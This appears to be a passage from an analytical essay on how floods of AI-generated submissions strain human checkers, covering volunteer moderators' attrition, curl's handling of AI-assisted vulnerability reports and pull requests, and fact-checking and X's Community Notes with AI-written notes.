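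People in laboratory experiments also overlook things they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that people searching cluttered pictures for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. A flood of bad submissions should therefore make each one somewhat easier to catch, because checkers come to expect them, but more would still get through in total. At those rates, people searching a thousand pictures would miss 3 of 10 tools when tools are rare and 35 of 500 when they are common.

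These tasks all involve quick judgments, so the findings apply better to moderators than to a referee who spends a day on a paper. Session length also matters. An arXiv moderator who screens ten papers in ten minutes stops well before the point where Mackworth's volunteers had clearly got worse, but someone who patrols a large forum all evening works past it. For longer reviews, the slow rise in error at ICLR is a better but imperfect guide.

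### When departures cause more departures

Tired checkers can rest, but those who quit may never come back, which leaves more work for the others and may lead some of them to quit as well. This loop could produce hysteresis, so it is worth working out how strong it would have to be to do so.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that N volunteers share a load of L hours of checking a week, and that 20 new people join each month. The share of volunteers who quit in a month is 10%, plus 0.4% times the square of the weekly hours each person works. That comes to 12.5% at 2.5 hours a week, 20% at 5 hours and 50% at 10 hours. The size of the team changes each month by

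dN/dt = 20 − N(0.1 + 0.004(L/N)²)

| Load (hours a week) | Stable team size | Hours per person | Size below which the team keeps shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 180 | 1.7 | 20 |
| 400 | 160 | 2.5 | 40 |
| 500 | 100 | 5 | 100 |
| More than 500 | None | – | Any size |

The team's tipping threshold is a load of 500 hours. Slightly above that, people leave faster than others join, and each departure leaves more work for the rest. If the load jumps from 400 hours to 600, the team shrinks from 160 to 40 in about 22 months. The team recovers if the load drops back to 400 before then, but if it drops later, the remaining volunteers still have too much to do and keep leaving. A team of 30 could start growing again only if the load fell to about 350 hours or some new recruits joined.

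A team can tip, with departures leading to faster departures, only if a 1% increase in each person's hours raises the share who quit by more than 1%. In the example, this happens above five hours a week. If doubling people's hours only doubled their chance of quitting, a team half the size would lose as many people each month as the full team, so losses wouldn't speed up as the team shrank.

Recruitment matters just as much. With 40 new people a month instead of 20, the same team could handle up to 1,000 hours of work. *Organization Science* may have avoided trouble through recruitment, even if the workload made its editors less enthusiastic. But as the slow decline in the example shows, a team can pass its threshold and look fairly healthy for a year or more, so a few years without a collapse don't prove that the load is safe.

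### Strain, burnout and actual exits

Burnout combines exhaustion, cynicism about the work and a reduced sense of doing it well, usually after prolonged stress. Each part could reduce capacity in a different way, even if nobody resigns. Exhausted people do fewer checks. Cynical people may carry on but stop reading carefully, which pushes review towards the proxy evaluation described earlier. People who feel that their work achieves little may stop offering their time, as the reviewers do in Achim's model.

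A refused invitation isn't a measure of burnout, because people also refuse when they are on holiday, don't know the subject or have already agreed to another review. Silverchair's report mentions complicated software as another burden on reviewers. A publisher could test whether load drives people away by following individual reviewers for several years and checking whether those who received the most requests were the most likely to stop reviewing completely. A fall in the share of invitations accepted across the whole pool can't show this, because it mixes people who have quit with people who are being more selective.

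In *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, Gilbert (2026) writes as both a researcher and a moderator of AskHistorians, a Reddit community where experts answer questions about history. Its moderators remove any reply that isn't a thorough answer. Since late 2022 they have struggled with AI-generated answers, and they must now judge whether a person wrote an answer as well as whether it shows expertise. Gilbert calls moderation stressful, unsupported and "profoundly un-fun".

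However, the people Gilbert describes leaving are members. People on the forum increasingly accuse each other of using AI, and the accused are often real experts, in one case a famous historian. The moderators delete public accusations, but they sometimes make the same mistake and ban real people. Gilbert has seen members withdraw after being wrongly flagged.

This could form its own feedback loop. AI answers make moderators more suspicious, their suspicion drives away some experts, and the forum is left with fewer good answers and fewer potential moderators. Wikipedia may have lost newcomers to strict quality control in much the same way. AskHistorians has an appeals system, which should bring some experts back, but appeals also take moderators' time. Gilbert gives no figures for how many members or moderators have left.

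Her account also doesn't separate the effect of volume from that of unpleasant material. AskHistorians moderators also remove Holocaust denial, which is upsetting in a way that a dull chatbot essay isn't. For paid moderators on social media, distressing material is often the main problem. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit over post-traumatic stress disorder and other harm among moderators who reviewed graphic content. That case is evidence that the content moderators review can injure them, but it doesn't show how many harmless but worthless posts a volunteer will read before giving up.

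Gilbert, Silverchair, and Gartenberg and colleagues document refusals, heavier workloads and frustration, but none of them links a rise in AI-written material to reviewers, editors or moderators leaving. Any of these problems could come before someone leaves, though people often complain about volunteer work for years and keep doing it.

Reddit and Wikipedia already log moderators' actions, so researchers could run a better test by comparing communities that received a sudden wave of AI text with similar ones that didn't. They would need to track how many hours each moderator worked, when each one stopped, and how long finding a replacement took. Ideally, they would also distinguish moderators who quit from those who moved to another volunteer role. If the share quitting rose more than proportionally with hours worked, and new recruits didn't fill the gap, the community would have the kind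 of feedback that can push it past a tipping point.

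## Software maintainers and AI-written bug reports

Software maintainers run open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, use and change. Strangers can report faults and propose changes, and a few maintainers, many of them unpaid, judge everything that comes in. They have to be more careful than forum moderators, because a report they ignore may describe a real security hole, while wrongly deleting a forum answer usually does little harm.

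The best-documented case is curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet, with about thirty billion installations on phones, cars and servers. Daniel Stenberg, who founded and leads the project, regularly publishes figures on the security reports it receives. The figures are one maintainer's account, but the project also publishes the reports once it has dealt with them, so outsiders can check much of what he writes.

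### The end of curl's rewards

Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) describes how the curl project handles a security report. The report goes privately to a security team of seven through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. The team tries to work out whether it describes a vulnerability (a flaw an attacker could exploit), an ordinary bug, or neither. This takes hours or days and usually several people. If the vulnerability is real, they write a fix, identify which versions of curl it affects, and publish a detailed warning.

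From April 2019, people who found a vulnerability in curl could also claim a reward. Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) records 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in payments. Over 15% of reports turned out to be vulnerabilities in the early years, but the share fell below 5% in 2025.

In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg classed about 20% of that year's reports as "AI slop", such as confident descriptions of flaws that didn't exist. Removing all of these would have raised the share of real vulnerabilities only from about 5% to 6%. Most of the bad reports weren't obviously AI-written, although Stenberg suspected that AI had also misled many of the people who wrote them. AI-powered tools also found real flaws, including all three vulnerabilities awaiting publication in mid-December 2025, according to his weekly email. A week later, he reported twelve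 new submissions on HackerOne, none of them confirmed.

Curl ended the rewards on 31 January 2026 and moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, the site that hosts its code. Stenberg had considered charging people to submit reports, but thought handling international payments would create more work and a fee would deter some people with real findings. HackerOne lowers the reputation of users who send bad reports, but they can open a new account.

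Reports became less frequent in February, though Stenberg noted that some slop had already reached the new inbox. GitHub's reporting system lacked features the team needed, so curl went back to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. By April, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), slop was no longer a problem. The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities was back to 15–16%, and many more of the other reports described real bugs. Almost all reporters now used AI, and they were sending about twice as many reports as in 2025.

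It is hard to tell how much ending the rewards contributed to the junk reports stopping. They didn't return when curl went back to HackerOne, so the change of site probably wasn't the main reason. Stenberg mostly credits better tools, as quoted in the Swedish trade press article *New problem* (Elektroniktidningen). Money alone hadn't caused the earlier rise in junk reports either, since HackerOne's figures showed no comparable rise at other open-source projects that paid rewards, such as Ruby and Node.

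People kept finding real flaws in curl after the rewards ended. In the first half of 2026, the project published more vulnerabilities than in the previous three years combined, and in June Stenberg expected the year's total to exceed 70.

### How many reports can seven people check?

In July 2025, Stenberg estimated that each report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours each. He works on curl full-time, about 50 hours a week, but said his colleagues might have only three hours a week. If that is true of all six colleagues, they have 18 hours a week between them.

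The table shows how many hours of work the reports would take, given their number at three different times, assuming each report takes an hour from Stenberg and an hour from each of 2.5 colleagues on average.

| Period | Reports a week | Stenberg's hours | Colleagues' hours (18 available) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| A week in April 2026 | 7 | 7 | 17.5 |
| A week at the rate of late October 2026 | 70 | 70 | 175 |

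The colleagues can handle at most about seven reports a week. They could handle fourteen if each took half an hour, but only two if each took three hours. The 2025 load of two a week was therefore already close to the limit if reports were difficult.

Reports also seem to have become slower to check. In *The pressure* (2026), a post from late May, Stenberg wrote that more than one report a day was arriving and that he spent almost all his days on them. Assuming a 50-hour week, that is up to seven hours per report, compared with up to three hours a year earlier. His October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), say that better reports take longer to assess and rarely come with a fix.

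Higher-quality reports and more reports both add to maintainers' work, but volume matters more. Suppose that checking any report takes 3.5 person-hours, and that fixing a confirmed vulnerability and publishing the warning takes another eight (an invented figure). Two reports a week with 5% confirmed take about 8 hours, and seven a week with 16% confirmed take about 33. If the confirmed share had risen to 16% but the number of reports had stayed at two, the work would have grown by less than a quarter.

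In this example, the team's time is much better spent than before, because each confirmed vulnerability takes 30 hours instead of 78. Users get safer software, so it would be odd to call this a failure of checking. But the maintainers still have four times as much to do, and other work suffers. In early June, Stenberg apologised to curl's developers because security reports had kept him from reviewing the code changes they were waiting to add.

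The reports also arrive very unevenly. On 14 May, curl received 18 within 24 hours, which Stenberg said was as many as it used to get in two months. A team with barely enough hours for an average week will take a long time to work through that many reports.

When Stenberg asked other maintainers on social media, people from more than 25 projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they had seen the same trend as curl. The poll was informal and probably attracted people with the same problem, so it can't show how common the problem is.

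### Correct reports that don't matter

A maintainer can ignore a reported flaw in good conscience once it is clearly made up. But Stenberg rejects the suggestion that curl should ignore all AI-assisted reports. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he points out that most are accurate and that a real vulnerability endangers users no matter who or what found it.

Many of the accurate reports don't matter much, however. AI tools are good at finding bugs and worse at judging whether an attacker could use them. Three large scans of curl in 2026 show how minor most of the findings are:

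- In May, a scan with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's team agreed with one.
- In June, a security engineer from the firm Trail of Bits, working in cooperation with OpenAI, found 22 issues of varying severity. Stenberg's team treated one as a vulnerability.
- In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that curl had asked to join, sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, as Stenberg describes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). Even the scanner's own analysis rated 44 of them low in severity and the other one medium.

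These reports resemble the correct but unimportant papers in Bichler and Gopal's model of journals. Those papers get past software filters because they contain no errors. Asking for code that triggers the flaw would screen out invented bugs, but not real bugs that occur only with a combination of settings nobody uses.

Curl can't dismiss every minor vulnerability either. As Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), a reporter can appeal to the body that oversees the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and somebody else may then list the flaw. He has started to reject more of the far-fetched ones, on the grounds that they don't hurt any users. This reduces the work by narrowing what counts as worth a warning, which may well be sensible, since every warning also makes work for the companies that use curl.

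### Could the flood sustain itself?

At least two feedback loops add to curl's load. The first starts when curl publishes a vulnerability and its fix. Stenberg writes that people immediately give these to AI tools to look for similar mistakes, so dealing with one report brings in others. If 16% of reports are confirmed, this loop would sustain itself only if each published vulnerability prompted more than six new reports. Stenberg doesn't say how many it prompts.

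The second comes from duplicates, which arise when several people run the same tools on the same code and find the same bug. While reports are private, a later reporter can't see that the team already has one, so a slow response leaves more time for duplicates to arrive. Repeated requests keep a computer server overloaded in a similar way.

But curl has a limited number of flaws to report, and each fix leaves fewer. Much of the load comes from people finding old errors faster than before, whereas in the error-stock model from the first section, uncorrected errors produce more errors. The June release fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities, one of which had been in the code since 2001.

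Stenberg is convinced that the flood of reports will end, though he doesn't know whether that will take six months or four years. He suggests watching the age of newly found flaws. If the tools were running out of old flaws, the median age should fall sharply, but in June it was still more than six years. Better tools may also keep finding flaws that earlier tools missed, and developers keep adding new flaws. Even a temporary flood can last long enough to drive maintainers away.

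### A month without reports

From 1 July until 3 August 2026, curl accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with paid support contracts. Stenberg wrote in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that the maintainers needed a rest.

Stenberg writes in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that the pause went very well. Within days the maintainers felt relieved and again had time for features, documentation and holidays. Only one person emailed him a vulnerability report despite the pause. The number of open bug reports and code changes on GitHub rose during the month, but the team brought it back to normal before the pause ended. No new customers bought support contracts to get round the pause, which Stenberg takes as a sign that companies weren't worried.

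This is one of the few cases in which an overloaded group deliberately cut its load. The group recovered quickly, so it seems to have behaved more like an ordinary queue than a system stuck in a bad state. But the pause was too short to be a full test, and the load came back for outside reasons. October's release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, and later that month Stenberg wrote in his weekly email that about ten new reports were arriving each day.

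The risk to users is harder to judge. In September, an Anthropic researcher using the company's scanner reported a serious flaw in curl that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. Curl brought its next release forward to fix it. If the researcher had found the flaw in early July, the report would have waited a month. An attacker probably would not have found the same flaw in that month, but such duplicate discoveries are more likely than they used to be because many people now run similar tools.

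Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities openly on GitHub. Only the more serious reports, which had made up less than a tenth of submissions, stay private. Stenberg doesn't expect each report to take less work, but he hopes more people will share that work. Public reports should also reduce duplicates, at least from people who check existing reports before submitting. However, attackers can now see minor flaws a little earlier.

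### AI-written code changes

Anyone can also send an open-source project a pull request, which is a proposed change to its code. Until early 2026, AI-written pull requests gave curl little trouble, because some 200 automated jobs tested each one before a person had to look at it. By October, the number of AI-assisted pull requests was rising steeply. Stenberg complained that some contributors sent long generated explanations and apparently didn't understand their own changes. Automated tests can show that code runs, but a maintainer still has to decide whether it belongs in the project.

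Curl responded by limiting each contributor to two open pull requests at a time. Someone with two open can't submit a third until a maintainer has dealt with one, so each contributor slows down when the maintainers do. arXiv's monthly quota, by contrast, lets in the same number of papers however busy the moderators are. Curl's limit doesn't restrict the number of contributors.

AI-written changes have done fairly well in academic studies of many projects. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects accepted 83.8% of pull requests made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, compared with 91.0% of human ones, and that review took about as long. Most rejections were due to the project's circumstances, such as someone else having already made the change.

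*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents, AI systems that write and submit changes largely on their own. Projects merged 71.5%, closed 21.6% without merging, and had left 6.9% open when the researchers collected the data. The results varied widely between agents:

| Agent | Share merged | Median time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex | 82.6% | under 1 hour |
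| Devin | 53.8% | 9 hours |
| GitHub's Copilot | 43.0% | 13 hours |

These agents are now old, and merge rates were not a clean measure of quality. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' fixes for slow code, found that acceptance depended heavily on the project. Projects that had merged at most 40% of earlier agent-written changes accepted 33% of the fixes, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Among the most receptive projects, 97% of the merged Codex fixes had no third-party review. Many of these changes probably came from people using an agent on their own project, who can approve its work in minutes. They are poor evidence of how a busy maintainer responds to a change from a stranger's agent.

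Other projects skip review more selectively. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at projects that sometimes merge changes without review. These projects skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of agents' bug fixes, which suggests that maintainers save their time for riskier changes. The rates for human changes ranged from 8% to 14%. Review of agents' changes was becoming more common, whereas we would expect it to become less common if maintainers were giving up.

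AI-written code takes somewhat more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds of review. Combined with the acceptance rates for Claude Code, this means about a fifth more rounds per merged change. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different samples, but an extra fifth is small compared with a doubling in the number of changes.

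Some changes never get an answer. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises research in which most rejections of agents' work were due to duplication, failed tests or reviewers abandoning the pull request. An abandoned pull request takes little of a maintainer's time, but nobody finds out whether the change was any good.

### Bans, limits and closed doors

*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) describes projects that have responded to bad AI-written changes by automatically closing pull requests, requiring approval before a person may send one, or no longer accepting them. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) identified ten countermeasures in popular projects' policies. The most common were closing pull requests, blocking users and forbidding autonomous agents.

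GitHub has made the strictest measures easier to apply. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) reports that maintainers can now limit how many pull requests a user has open, or turn off pull requests completely. Both settings should reduce the queue immediately, but both restrict careful contributors as well as careless ones.

Whether a closed channel counts as a collapse depends on what happens afterwards. Curl's July pause was a successful defence because it had a fixed end, the project reopened on time, and the maintainers came back in better shape. A project that closes because it can no longer cope, and stays closed after submissions have subsided, would be much closer to tipping. The closure could sustain itself, because people often become maintainers after years of sending in small changes, and without new help the remaining maintainers might never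 feel able to reopen.

We don't know how often this happens. Both studies of AI policies warn that strict rules may put off legitimate contributors, and both leave measuring the effect to future research. The evidence can also disappear. In the study of slop pull requests, seven of those collected were deleted before the researchers examined them.

The number of first-time contributors is a better sign of whether a project has scared off good contributors than the number of submissions, which also falls when only spammers leave. Curl's September release, whose development included the July pause, credited 85 contributors, 55 of them new, and 29 of the 43 people who wrote code for it were new. On that evidence, curl was still open to newcomers, at least before it limited pull requests in October. For projects that have closed, researchers would need to find the people who used to send good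 changes and see whether they moved to another project, kept their fixes to themselves or stopped contributing.

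## Fact-checkers and crowd-written notes on social media

False posts on social media can multiply before anyone checks them, unlike the bad bug reports that take up the curl team's time. People share a post, some of their followers share it again, and every hour of delay leaves the checkers with more to deal with. Copying made tipping possible in the error-stock model from the first section, and it is probably stronger on social media than in any of the cases so far.

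### When each false post leads to more than one other

Epidemiologists describe this kind of growth with the reproduction number, R, the average number of new infections that each infection causes. For a rumour, R is the average number of further shares that each share causes. If R is above 1, sharing grows each round until too few new people are left to reach, and if R is below 1, sharing shrinks until the rumour dies out.

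Suppose, using invented numbers, that each unchecked false post leads to 1.5 others the next day, and that checkers stop a share c of posts before anyone passes them on. The average number of new posts per false post is then R = 1.5(1 − c), and the rumour dies out only if c is more than one third. A team that can make 300 checks a day can stop a third of 900 posts, so its critical load is 900 posts a day. At 1,200 posts a day it can stop only a quarter, so R is 1.125 and the rumour keeps growing.

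If the rumour starts at 800 posts a day, it shrinks to 750 the next day and is gone within six days. If it starts at 1,000, it grows to 1,050 the next day and about 1,660 after five days. The team makes the same 300 checks a day in both cases, so 900 posts a day is a tipping threshold. A surge past it starts growth that continues after the surge ends.

These figures assume that nobody starts new false rumours. If people start 100 a day, the point of no return drops from 900 to 700, and at 200 a day it drops to 500. At 300 a day, the new rumours alone take up all the checks, leaving no safety margin. Synthetic content could therefore lower the point of no return even if readers are no more likely to share it than other false posts.

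### Do the published models tip?

Tambuscio, Ruffo and colleagues (2015), in *Fact-checking Effect on Viral Hoaxes*, worked out how much checking it takes to get rid of a hoax. In their model, each person believes the hoax, knows it is false, or has no opinion. People with no opinion pick one up from their neighbours, and the hoax's credibility, α, tilts them towards believing it. At each step, a believer checks the hoax with probability v and becomes a debunker, and anyone can forget the matter with probability f. The hoax disappears if

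v ≥ 2αf/(1 − α)

If people have a 10% chance of forgetting at each step, believers need an 8.6% chance of checking when α is 0.3 and an 80% chance when α is 0.8. The speed of sharing doesn't appear in the formula because corrections spread the same way as the hoax, so faster sharing spreads both faster.

This is a real threshold but not a tipping threshold, because belief falls without a jump as checking increases, and each level of checking leads to only one long-run level of belief. With α at 0.3 and the spreading rate from Tambuscio and colleagues' simulations, 83% of people end up believing the hoax if nobody checks it. That falls to 23% if believers have a 5% chance of checking, 3% if the chance is 8%, and zero if it is 8.6%.

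However, the model has no limit on checking, so if the number of believers doubles, the number of checks does too. Suppose instead that believers would check with a 10% chance, which is enough to eliminate the hoax without a limit, but no more than 1% of the population can check at each step. Once five-sixths of people have an opinion, as they do in the long run, the hoax still dies out if fewer than about 17% of the population believe it. Above that, it grows until about 56% do. The system now has two stable states, although raising the limit from 1% to 1.3% would be enough to remove the one in which the hoax persists.

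*A Stochastic ISCS Markov Model for Fake News Propagation* (Rovira, 2026) also puts no limit on checking. People who hear the rumour become either spreaders or checkers, so a rumour that spreads quickly also produces checkers quickly. At the start, R is the number of people each spreader contacts multiplied by the chance that a contact starts spreading the rumour too. Three contacts and a chance of one half would give the 1.5 in the illustration. Rovira acknowledges that the model assumes checkers are always right and everyone behaves alike.

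People on real networks also don't mix evenly. In *Network Segregation in a Model of Misinformation and Fact-checking*, Tambuscio, Oliveira and colleagues (2018) divided people into a gullible group and a sceptical one. When people forgot slowly, separating the groups helped the hoax because fewer corrections reached the gullible. When they forgot quickly, separation made little difference to the total number of believers. *Spatial Games of Fake News* (2022) found that spreaders form echo chambers, which make a hoax harder to eliminate, but that well-targeted checking sometimes worked as well with a fifth as many fact-checkers. A single threshold for a whole platform is therefore unlikely, since the same number of checks may be enough in one community and far too few in another.

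What people do when they recognise a falsehood also matters. *The Impact of Effective Participation in Stopping Misinformation* (Gomez, Junior and Rodriguez, 2023) compares people who only decline to share it with people who also get the sender to stop. When each spreader contacts three people in turn and sceptics only decline, the rumour can take off once more than 33% of people would spread it. If the first sceptic also stops the sender, the threshold rises to 54%. With unlimited contacts, the first threshold falls to zero, but the second never falls below 50%.

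Even a rumour that takes off may not leave a platform permanently overloaded. In the model by Alyami, Hamadouche and Hussain (2026), *Stochastic Delayed Dynamics of Rumor Propagation with Awareness and Fact-Checking*, people who lose interest never become spreaders again, so every rumour eventually ends, and the threshold determines whether there is a big outbreak first. This seems right for a single news story, but a platform could stay overloaded if new rumours kept replacing old ones, or if people forgot corrections and believed the same rumour again. The model's delay slows the rumour rather than the fact-checkers, so the model can't show how much harm a slow check does.

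### About 250 fact-checks a day

The number of professional fact-checking organisations has stopped growing. Duke University's Reporters' Lab counted 437 active fact-checking projects in June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024 (Ryan, 2026, *2026 census*). Ten opened in 2025 and more than 30 stopped. There are still more than twice as many as at the end of 2016.

The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) surveyed 141 organisations, and about three-quarters described themselves as financially vulnerable or in crisis. In 2025, 38% cut full-time staff and 23% added some. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, pays many of them to check posts, but it ended that programme in the United States in 2025. Meta's average share of their revenue fell from 45.5% to 34.3% in a year.

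Output has fallen slightly too. Many fact-checkers add a standard tag to their articles so that search engines can find them. Ryan (2025), in *2025 census*, counted about 40,500 tagged articles in the first five months of 2024 and 38,000 in the same months of 2025. That is about 250 a day worldwide, and some of them check the same claim. The count misses fact-checkers who don't use the tag, but even several times as many articles would be far fewer than the "hundreds of thousands of false claims" a day that Cunliffe-Jones (2026) mentions in *Fact-checking what matters*.

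At that rate, professionals check well under 1% of false claims, whereas in the illustration they would need to stop a third. Most false claims still don't spread widely, and the simplest explanation is that most have an R well below 1 even without fact-checking. Fact-checkers can make a difference to the few that otherwise would. By the same reasoning, losing 6% of the checks shouldn't tip the system unless those checks covered an unusual number of dangerous claims.

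Overload also doesn't seem to have caused the fall in capacity. Fact-checkers mostly blame a lack of funding, and Meta's decision to stop paying them in one country had little to do with the number of false posts. They do report extra work from synthetic material, and half of the organisations surveyed called deepfakes and other synthetic media a major challenge. But more than half had also built AI tools into their own work, mainly for research and translation.

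In September 2026, Meta began testing user-written notes in 16 Latin American countries, as a step towards replacing professional fact-checking there with them. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that the board, which reviews Meta's moderation, objected partly because the notes often rely on fact-checkers' work. If so, ending professional fact-checking could eventually weaken the notes.

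Meta says that notes now label twice as many posts a day in the United States as its old fact-checking programme did, but the number of labels is a poor measure of capacity because the two don't label the same posts. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked at posts that the news agency AFP's US bureau had debunked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of those on Instagram had a note, compared with 20.5% on X.

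### How X's Community Notes work

X, formerly Twitter, has the oldest and best-studied system of crowd-written notes. Contributors propose short notes that correct a post or add context, and other contributors rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, which in practice takes at least ten ratings.

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) analysed 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024, with about 35 million ratings from 583,285 people. X displayed 10.0% of the notes, but 30.2% of those later disappeared as more ratings came in, so only about 7% of all the notes appeared and stayed up.

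A shortage of raters explains only part of this. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that 54% of undecided notes have fewer than ten ratings, while the other 46% have at least ten and still lack agreement. More raters would help some of that 46%, but others concern questions on which people disagree. Requiring agreement protects readers from one-sided notes, but it also means some false posts will never get a note, however much capacity X adds.

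Notes also tend to arrive late. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites a median delay of 18.1 hours between a post and its note. Half of a post's reposts typically happen within 6.25 hours. For notes on health, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that the first note took a median of 10.4 hours to appear and voting took another 7.2. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that notes written later were less likely to succeed.

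Notes have a substantial effect once they appear. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after X attached a note, and another in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. Notes also roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post. Deletion is the kind of intervention that did best in the model by Gomez and colleagues.

A rough calculation shows how much the delay matters. Suppose that reposts tail off steadily, with a half-life of 6.25 hours, that R is 1.5 without notes, and that every false post gets a note. If the two studies' percentages apply to all the reposts that would have followed the note, R becomes:

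| When the note appears | Reposts still to come | R if notes cut them by 46% | R if notes cut them by 62% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.1 hours after the post | 13% | 1.41 | 1.38 |
| 7.2 hours | 45% | 1.19 | 1.08 |
| 2 hours | 80% | 0.95 | 0.76 |

At the typical delay, notes barely slow such a rumour even with complete coverage. The 7.2-hour row shows what would happen if somebody wrote a good note immediately and only the voting took time. That would be a big improvement, but it would not stop a rumour with an R of 1.5. It could stop one with an R of 1.2, so faster notes could matter a great deal near the threshold. Real reposting is much more uneven than this calculation assumes, and a late note could still help if a post goes viral again after three days.

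### AI writes the notes and people rate them

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers connect AI systems that propose notes. People still decide which notes to display. According to Miller and colleagues, who work for X's owner, AI writers have helped raise the number of notes displayed each day by 86%. Their own system, the Community Writer, wrote 52% of the notes displayed in June 2026 while receiving 22% of the ratings. For each rating it received, it produced almost four times as many displayed notes as all other writers combined.

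Part of that advantage comes from how the system selects posts. One model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note, other models screen the drafts, and the system withdraws notes that are doing badly so that nobody wastes more ratings on them. This uses scarce attention sensibly, but it steers the AI writer towards posts on which people can agree. The advantage therefore doesn't show that AI would do as well on the disputed claims that human contributors take on.

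AI writers seem to add to human work more than they replace it. Of the posts that had a helpful note, 42% had only AI-written ones. If none of those posts would otherwise have had a helpful note, AI increased the number of posts with one by about 72%, which is broadly consistent with the 86% rise in displayed notes. But some people may not have written a note because an AI note was already there, which would make the true gain smaller.

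AI-written notes did less well in an earlier field test. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), X displayed 13.1% of the AI's notes and 18.0% of human ones, and the AI's successful notes took a median of 7.4 hours to qualify, compared with 5.9 for human notes. The AI submitted its notes later, so they collected fewer ratings. Arora and colleagues report that when the same people rated both kinds of note on the same post, they preferred the AI's. By June 2026 lateness was largely no longer a problem for the Community Writer, which submitted the first note on 60% of the posts where it competed with other writers.

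AI has made notes easy to write, so the shortage has moved from writers to raters, much as it moved from authors to reviewers at journals. X therefore limits how many notes an AI writer can submit each day based on its hit rate, which is the share of its recent notes that people found helpful minus the share they found unhelpful. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. Human writers average about 1.4% on a similar measure. A developer who submits many poor notes soon faces a lower limit, whereas arXiv's monthly limit is the same for careful and careless authors.

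X is also experimenting with ways to get more from each contributor. Since February 2026, its chatbot Grok has drafted some notes and revised them in response to ratings and suggestions, as *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes. In another method, summarised in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), an AI combines existing notes into several new drafts, and a simulated jury of varied raters picks the best one for people to judge.

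The volunteers may be subject to a feedback loop. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the share of notes rated helpful had been falling since May 2024, and suggested that note writers may give up if nobody sees their notes. Losing human writers wouldn't matter much if AI could replace them, but people who stop writing may also stop rating. Nobody has shown that this is happening on a large scale. The rise in displayed notes since 2025 suggests that the system as a whole was still coping.

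### Checking a claim once for all its copies

A repost on X carries the original post's note, so contributors only have to check the post once. Claims that people repeat in new posts or on other platforms are harder to handle, because each new post normally needs its own note. Arora and colleagues tested whether existing notes could cover these copies. They searched Bluesky, a rival platform, for 340 claims that had received notes on X in one week of May 2026, and found 140 of them, in 916 matches between a claim and a post.

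In 48% of the matches, the note already existed when the Bluesky post appeared, so a reader could in principle have seen the correction immediately. The automated system found about 70% of known matches, and 73% of the matches it reported were correct. More than a quarter of its labels would therefore have been wrong or irrelevant, so a platform would need a person to check them before applying them. But checking that a note fits takes much less work than researching the claim again.

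In the earlier illustration, if each of the 300 daily checks also dealt with two copies, the critical load would rise from 900 posts a day to 2,700. Reusing checks works best against exact or close copies. Generative AI makes it easy to reword a claim or invent a slightly different one, and matching software would have to recognize these variants.

Platforms also use software to remove or restrict posts directly. The European Union requires large platforms to report these decisions and to say how many moderators they employ. Drolsbach and Pröllochs analysed 156 million decisions from about two months of 2023. Platforms detected and decided most cases automatically, although X reported that humans made all of its decisions. TikTok made more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X, so the two platforms evidently counted different things or enforced very different rules.

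Misinformation was a fairly rare reason for these decisions. Software can recognise nudity or a known spam link in a fraction of a second, but somebody usually has to check whether a political claim is true. The European Commission said in May 2024 that X had cut its moderation team by almost 20% since its previous report and reduced its coverage from eleven EU languages to seven. These figures are old and don't show whether the remaining moderators were overloaded, but they suggest that automation helps moderators least where synthetic content is hardest to judge.

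### Does more false content mean more exposure?

The main objection to all these calculations is that people's attention is limited. People don't read ten times as many posts when AI makes posts ten times as easy to write. If false posts compete for the same readers, each one gets fewer views and shares, so R falls as the number of false posts rises. The checkers' load could then grow tenfold while readers saw about as much false content as before.

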